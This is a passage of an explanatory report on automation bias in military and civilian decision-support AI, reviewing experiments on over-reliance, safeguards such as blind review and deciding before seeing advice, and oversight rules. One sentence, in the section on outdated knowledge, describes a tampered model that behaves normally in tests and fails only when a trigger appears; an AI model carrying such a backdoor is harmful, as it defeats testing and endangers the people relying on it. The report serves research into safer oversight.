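### Where the machine made little difference

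In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The trainees watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each and decided whether to shoot a person who approached friendly soldiers. The person might hold a rifle or only a camera or phone. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to whether trainees chose correctly.

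The trainees could see the person for themselves, and the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the warning led some trainees to ignore the labels, while others may have preferred to rely on what they saw. Every group received the warning, so the experiment cannot show how much it mattered. With only 81 participants, the experiment also produced some estimates that are too imprecise to distinguish a sizeable effect from none.

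In a field study with American cadets, *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an assistant's advice influences moral choices. They assigned 41 cadets to work with a robot assistant for three months and 21 to work with a human one. The cadets then faced a hypothetical war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. Their assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians. About half of the cadets shifted their decisions in response, 49 per cent with the robot and 48 per cent with the human. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of the 30 who had shifted did so again.

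There was no correct answer, so none of these cadets' choices could be counted as a mistake. Every cadet received advice, so we don't know how many would have changed their minds just because someone asked again. But the near-identical figures are further evidence that people may be responding to advice as such, at least after months of getting used to its source.

### Why the results diverge

The studies' results differ partly because they measure different things. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after advice, while Holbrook's reversed 58 per cent of theirs in rounds where the robot disagreed. Horowitz and Kahn's figure covers all rounds with advice, and in about half of those the adviser confirmed the participant's answer, so their participants may have changed their answers in as many as 46 per cent of disagreements. *Black Box Warfare* compares how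 readily people approve strikes on a machine's advice and on a person's.

The studies also differ in what participants could see and when the advice appeared.

| Study | What participants could check | Answer before advice? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Accurate gauges on the same screen, while busy with another task | No | Followed 65% of wrong instructions |
| Horowitz and Kahn | A partly hidden aircraft, seen for seven or ten seconds | Yes | Changed 23% of all answers after advice |
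| Holbrook and colleagues | Their own memory | Yes | Reversed 58% of answers when contradicted |
| Dratsch and colleagues | The full scan, which takes skill to read | No | Accuracy of 20% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong |
| Dobos and colleagues | A video of the person approaching | No | No significant effect |

People seem to rely most on advice when they are unsure of their own judgment. The Australian trainees could usually tell a rifle from a camera and ignored the labels. In the robot experiment, participants who kept their answers despite disagreement had an average initial confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed them. More experienced radiologists were less likely to follow wrong suggestions, and Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers more often in harder rounds. The officer with one ambiguous picture of a walled compound is more like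 the inexperienced radiologists than the Australian trainees, and so is probably more likely to rely on advice.

People sometimes follow wrong advice for reasons other than uncertainty. The students in Skitka's simulated flights could have caught a wrong instruction by glancing at a gauge, but they were busy and often did not look.

Answering before seeing any advice does not reliably protect people. Participants in the robot experiment answered first and still deferred to the advice more often than not. A first answer probably helps more when it rests on evidence the person can look at again than when it is partly a guess. However, this conclusion comes from comparing very different tests, because no experiment in the table varied the order of answer and advice while keeping the task the same.

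Kahn and colleagues quote Lyell and Coiera's review, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In several of these experiments, the advice was right only about half of the time, and participants usually had no way to find out. Such tests can't reproduce the trust an officer builds after seeing 300 correct labels in a row, so they may understate how readily people follow a good system when it fails.

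High stakes appear to make people more reluctant to kill, but not necessarily more critical of machines. Israeli personnel were especially wary of the software when civilians were at risk. In the robot experiment, participants who first identified an ally were less likely to change their minds than those who first identified an enemy. Both results suggest that people resist recommendations to strike more than recommendations to hold fire. That is reassuring in the water depot case, but it would not help an officer whose software wrongly labelled a barracks "civilian".

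People's reported trust in AI is also a poor guide to how they act. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes a survey in which American officers rated hypothetical AI-enhanced weapons and, overall, questioned the merits of teaming up with machines. The West Point cadets were similarly doubtful, and more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans. But they followed the algorithm's advice about as often as the human analyst's.

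### Whether knowing about AI helps

Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a little knowledge of AI may increase reliance and a lot may reduce it. The West Point study did not confirm this. Across its 870 rounds with wrong advice, neither a participant's background in AI nor their opinion of it predicted whether they would make the error. The analysis tested for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a rise followed by a fall. The doctors in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of AI training, but the planted errors still lowered their scores.

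These studies measured general knowledge of AI. Horowitz and Kahn asked whether people could program, whether they had used a translation website and whether they knew that such websites use AI. A person could answer yes to all three without knowing which aircraft the algorithm would confuse. Similarly, an officer with a computer science degree may not know that her classifier mistakes walled yards with masts for barracks.

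The experiments therefore do not directly test the claim that decision makers go wrong because they do not know a system's error pattern. A direct test would give two groups of officers the same wrong labels, after telling one group only that the software is 90 per cent accurate and telling the other where it fails. The warning to the Australian trainees comes closest, but it was general and gave them no reason to doubt one label more than another.

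### What the experiments leave untested

None of these studies tested a president, a minister or a senior commander in a crisis. The West Point cadets were 22 years old on average, and identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable substitute for senior decision makers because they also lack long experience with AI. The two groups may be similar in their knowledge of AI, but a leader in a crisis also has advisers who disagree, allies to consult and a reputation to protect. Those pressures could make a leader either more suspicious of a machine's conclusion or more willing to accept it. Kahn and colleagues call for tests of older officers and of teams, since an army's procedures can require its staff to trust software more than it deserves even if no individual would.

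Participants in the military experiments also always knew, or thought they knew, whether advice came from a person or a machine, unlike the commanders who planned to intercept the Chinese ship. An experiment on undisclosed AI use would give officers a finished intelligence report, vary whether a chatbot had produced its central claim, and tell only some of them whether it had. It would have to include missed warnings as well as false ones, because staff may have expected Maven to flag old records and taken the absence of a flag to mean the records were current.

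Rare errors are harder to study. In the aircraft experiments the advice was wrong in about half of the rounds, so each participant encountered several mistakes in 12 minutes. An officer whose system is wrong once in 200 cases might work for weeks before encountering a mistake, and by then she may have stopped looking for them. A realistic experiment would have to run for weeks with people doing their ordinary work, and the 8.3 per cent measured at West Point is not a substitute for its result.

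## Which safeguards help people see a system's limits

A military image classifier may mislabel walled yards with masts as barracks. An officer who does not know this could learn it in training, read it on the screen, or hear it from a colleague who has examined the image without seeing the classifier's label. Her army could also stop using the software for decisions that nobody has time to check. These safeguards address different failures, so one that informs an officer about the error may not help if she is rushed.

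### Teaching people where a system fails

AI literacy courses usually explain how software learns from examples and why gaps in the examples lead to errors. This general knowledge has not worked well as a safeguard so far. It did not predict who followed wrong advice in the West Point study, and 20 hours of AI training did not protect the doctors in Pakistan from planted errors.

Knowing how a particular system fails looks more useful. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong tested 225 participants across three tasks, including classifying satellite images, and told some of them how well the AI performed on particular kinds of case. These descriptions could raise accuracy by helping participants recognise more of the AI's failures and rely on it more where it was accurate. The participants were not officers under pressure, but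 this is the most direct evidence that knowing an error pattern changes decisions.

People can also learn about a system's failures by experiencing them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though the researchers cautioned that such training might not be enough to prevent complacency. Michael Hay, an army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, wants soldiers to practise with AI that is wrong, degraded or manipulated, as they practise with map and compass in case GPS fails. He also wants the army to test whether tired units make more errors with such AI than rested ones.

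People tend to miss rare errors because they stop expecting them, and practice before deployment does not solve this problem. Airports deal with it by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. An army could mix labels it knows to be wrong into an officer's ordinary work, which would keep her looking for errors and measure how many she catches. Somebody would have to withdraw each planted label before anyone acted on it, and she might learn to spot only the kinds of error that were planted.

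The main worry about teaching people a little about AI is that it may raise their confidence more than their skill. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggested this. Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, found that when people solved logic problems with a chatbot's help, those who knew more about AI were more confident but less accurate in judging how well they had done. Smooth experience can have the same effect, even on an insider. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, quote an email in which Tesla's then president, Jon McNeill, admitted driving past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls while the car steered itself. He wrote it in the weeks before the first fatal American crash involving the same software.

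Knowledge also goes out of date. Boeing added software to its 737 Max that could push the nose down to prevent a stall, but did not explain it well to pilots. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The pilots were highly trained, but on an aircraft that had since changed. Testing can also miss failures. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that an enemy could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests and fails only when a particular trigger appears. Training could not teach users to recognize that error pattern if testers had never seen it.

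Political leaders are harder to teach than analysts because they have little time and may use the knowledge only once in a term of office. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a report for British intelligence bodies, recommended short, optional expert briefings immediately before high-stakes meetings that depend on AI-enriched intelligence. A minister needs someone in the room who can tell her which claims came from a classifier and how often it is wrong in similar cases, but she doesn't need to know how it works. Because the briefings are optional, they may not reach the ministers who are most confident that they don't need them.

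### What the screen shows

A screen can give the officer this knowledge when she needs it. It could replace "military, 0.91" with the date of the photograph, whether a person or a program assigned the label, and when somebody last checked that label. It could also show how often the software was right in similar cases. In the invented figures used earlier, 620 of the province's 1,080 flags were walled yards with masts, and 20 of those were military. The officer would learn far more from "20 of 620 such flags were correct" than from the score or the software's overall accuracy of 90 per cent.

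Someone has to compile that record by checking what the flagged buildings really were. If inspectors have visited only 12 walled yards and found one barracks, the true share of barracks could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 per cent to almost 40 per cent. The display should show "1 of 12", because "8 per cent" would look more precise than it is. A software update may also make the old record worthless.

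The order in which a screen presents cases also matters. Hay asks the army to study how ranked lists, confidence scores and colour codes influence soldiers. Dror and colleagues (2012) have already tested ranked lists on 23 fingerprint examiners. They slipped altered lists of computer-suggested matches into the examiners' normal casework without telling them which cases were part of the study. The examiners made more false identifications near the top of a list, even when the correct print appeared further down.

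Explanations have mixed results. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had participants solve mazes with an AI's help, and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer easier to check. Whether an explanation makes checking easier probably accounts for much of the disagreement. For example, the officer can't test the label using a list of features in the picture, but she can if the explanation links to the second photograph, which shows the water tankers.

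Disclosing that AI wrote a passage addresses hidden offloading, which was the failure in the case of the Chinese ship. A commander who knows that a chatbot produced a claim can ask to see the original document. But disclosure may make people doubt everything with the label. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in Britain and the United States, who rated headlines labelled as AI-generated less accurate even when they were true. Analysts also have a reason to conceal their use of AI, because people who disclose it are trusted less, as Schilke and Reimann (2025) found across 13 experiments. An army would do better to have its software automatically record the origin of each passage and attach that record to the specific claim, so that readers don't discount the whole report.

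Users must divide their attention among all of these displays. When ice disrupted the speed readings of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 and the autopilot switched off, the crew faced so many alerts that they did not recognise a stall, although the stall warning was sounding. Familiar warnings are also easy to dismiss. The driver in the first fatal Tesla crash had ignored several warnings to keep his hands on the wheel, and some of CNN's sources said that staff ignored alerts about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. Staff could also come to ignore the inconsistency warnings that Palantir added to Maven afterwards.

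### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who have to answer before seeing an AI's suggestion must look at the evidence themselves. The best-known test of this is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which 199 people were asked to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave them suggestions, which were sometimes wrong. Some participants had to answer before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the suggestion with an explanation or a measure of confidence. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

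Later tests varied only whether people saw the AI's advice before or after making their own judgment. Agudo and colleagues (2024) had participants judge defendants in simulated criminal cases. When the advice was wrong, participants judged less accurately if they saw it before making their own judgment than if they saw it after. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

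Deciding first therefore makes people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. With a very accurate system, this can do more harm than good, because the harm from rejecting even a small share of its correct answers can outweigh the benefit of catching its errors. The practice suits cases in which the system is often wrong and the person can see something useful in the evidence. Both conditions hold for the flags in the officer's province. She should first describe what she sees in her own words, such as "walled yard, lorries, possibly tankers", because choosing between "military" and "civilian" would confine her to the classifier's categories.

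The radiologists who answered first took no longer overall. An officer with four minutes might still type something with little thought to make the label appear, and managers who judge her by how many cases she clears would encourage this.

### A second reviewer, and a duty to challenge

Working in pairs did not help Skitka's participants, but a second reviewer who has not seen the label or the first reviewer's answer has a better chance of catching an error. The 2004 arrest of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, shows why. After the train bombings in Madrid, an FBI computer search returned 20 possible matches for a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and Mayfield was fourth on the list. An FBI examiner identified the print as his. Two more FBI examiners, who knew the first examiner's conclusion, confirmed it, and so did a court-appointed expert. Spanish police then matched the print to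 an Algerian man, and Mayfield was released after two weeks in custody. The FBI later introduced blind verification for some cases.

Blind review keeps earlier conclusions from influencing a reviewer, but the same evidence can still mislead both reviewers. Two of the prints were unusually similar, and two officers looking at the same roof may both mistake a water depot for a barracks. Blind review also doubles the work, so an army might reserve it for cases where mistakes are likely or irreversible.

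An organisation can make someone permanently responsible for challenging the prevailing conclusion. After the official inquiry into the Iraq war criticised groupthink in the British government, the Ministry of Defence published a handbook, *The Good Operation* (2018), which tells staff that "everyone can challenge" and explains how to do it reasonably. In 2022 the ministry also set up an office for net assessment and challenge, which uses outside experts and war games. Staff could question an AI system's recommendation in the same way, by asking what else would produce the same label or what evidence would change it.

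Appointing someone to disagree has drawbacks. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that groups thought of more original ideas when someone sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. Challengers may also be wrong. In 1976 the American government invited outside critics, known as Team B, to contest the CIA's estimates of Soviet forces. The CIA raised some of its estimates, but many of Team B's claims proved exaggerated, including a forecast of about twice as many Backfire bombers as the Soviet Union built.

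Challenging a system's output helps only if someone with authority listens. British sub-postmasters, who ran local branches of the Post Office, reported for years that its accounting system showed shortfalls that did not exist. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite 736 wrongful prosecutions in the scandal. Many people doubted the software, but the managers who could have investigated it preferred to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing.

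### Which steps stay with people, and at what pace

The safeguards so far depend on a person having time to judge the software's answer. An institution can instead reserve some steps for people. For example, it might let software classify vehicles in open desert but have analysts classify buildings in towns. The software would then check the analysts' answers for conflicts with other records. This would keep the analysts practising the skill they need when the software fails.

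Evidence from medicine suggests that this practice matters. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. The study found the loss of skill among working clinicians that Bainbridge feared, but it was observational, so other changes may have contributed.

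Few rules limit where armies may use AI. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (2026) that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where AI may contribute to them. One supplier, Anthropic, insisted on restricting how the military could use its models, and the resulting dispute with the Pentagon went to court.

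A cap on cases per hour would address haste. American laboratories have worked under a similar limit for decades. After newspapers reported in 1987 that overworked technicians were missing cancers in cervical smears, federal rules limited each technician to 100 slides a day over at least eight hours, or nearly five minutes per slide. At a similar pace of 12 buildings an hour, the officer would need 90 hours to review 1,080 flags, so nine officers could do it in ten hours. The officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets was reviewing them at a rate of 180 an hour.

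Commanders would have a strong objection to a cap when missiles are incoming, because an enemy won't limit its attacks to fit the cap and a Patriot crew with a minute to act cannot take five. The objection is weak for a list of buildings that planners compiled before a war. A more serious problem is that a cap doesn't guarantee attention, and an officer can spend the five minutes looking at a label she has already accepted.

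### How the Army and the Navy organised their crews

Institutions shape these habits even when their equipment is nearly the same. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the US Army's Patriot batteries with the Navy's Aegis ships. Both systems use radar to track aircraft and missiles, and both can identify a threat and fire at it unless a person intervenes.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
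| Preferred way of working | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine and training favoured decisions by the crew |
| Automatic identification | A single mode | Separate functions that crews can switch on individually, such as querying an aircraft's signal or assigning an identity |
| Staffing and training | Rote drills, which critics said left little room for judgment | Several qualified sailors identify a track, and a 1991 manual warned that identification equipment might malfunction |

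The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and not to question the system, partly because a ballistic missile leaves only moments to respond. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it. In some of the 2003 incidents, a person had to confirm the engagement and did so on a track that the computer had misidentified. Because of the crews' training, this approval added almost no protection.

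The Navy's approach left identification to people, yet the crew of the Vincennes misread a correct display and killed 290 people, far more than the Patriot errors did. The 1991 manual also shows how distrust of equipment can lead to a strike. It told crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not answer correctly, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short. Officers who learn to doubt their software still need a safe default for when they cannot resolve the doubt.

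The comparison shows that a system's manufacturer cannot determine how much people will rely on it. The Navy's separate functions are also a useful model because a crew can hand one decision step to the system without handing over the next. The comparison cannot show which service was safer, because the two faced different threats, a few disasters make a poor sample, and nobody has published how many errors each crew structure prevented.

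### Rules that name the problem

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to understand the systems' capacities and limitations, interpret their output and override it. Providers must also enable these people to stay alert to automation bias, which the article describes as "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But governments can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation.

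None of this binds anyone yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for policing, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products such as medical devices. The amendment also weakened the general duty to train staff. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations previously had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy", but now have to support its development without guaranteeing any particular level. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not help the officer even if she served in a European army.

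*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias, and that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. Both criticisms fit the evidence. Skitka's participants followed wrong instructions even with the word "Verify" on the screen, and a software company cannot control whether a police force gives its staff 20 seconds or 20 minutes to check a result.

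The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Kahn and colleagues report that it urges states to train personnel to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems" and to mitigate automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, but it is not legally binding.

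The other text comes from a United Nations group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Its provisional version of May 2025 would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". States have kept negotiating since then, so the wording may have changed. A review conference is due to consider the group's work in November 2026. The text concerns weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so it largely excludes software that labels a building and leaves the decision to an officer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways find the same gap in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. They propose extending it so that a named person is accountable for each engagement and operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage.

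### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, would doubt that such a review achieves much. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot reliably do what these policies require, because they often fail to notice an algorithm's errors and may override it when it is right. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems seem legitimate even though the oversight is unreliable. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the person who approves each output, and if something goes wrong, that person takes much of the blame instead of those who chose the software.

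Official statements on military AI rely on the reassurance that humans make the decisions. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in 2026, according to Lyngaas. In September, witnesses at a congressional hearing countered that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

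Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the case. For the officer's classifier, the army would have to test how many false flags reviewers catch in four minutes, rather than simply state that they review every flag.

People do sometimes catch a system's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened reports of child neglect and abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had caused their software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could consult other information about the family, which gave them independent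 grounds for doubting the score. The result is evidence that oversight can work, and Green's proposal is to require this kind of evidence before relying on oversight.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar, accepts much of the diagnosis but thinks better institutions can make human oversight worthwhile. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he argues for treating overseers as fallible too, with measures such as collective decisions, limited terms and outside scrutiny of their work. Removing the person would also leave nobody to notice a case that no test anticipated, as Petrov did in 1983.

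Green's remedy is hardest to apply in the military cases, because democratic review requires information that armies keep secret. If an army disclosed that its classifier overlooks barracks without masts, an enemy could hide its barracks from the system by taking the masts down. A legislative committee or an inspector with security clearance could examine the evidence in private, but would need technical staff who can understand it and the power to stop the army from using the system.
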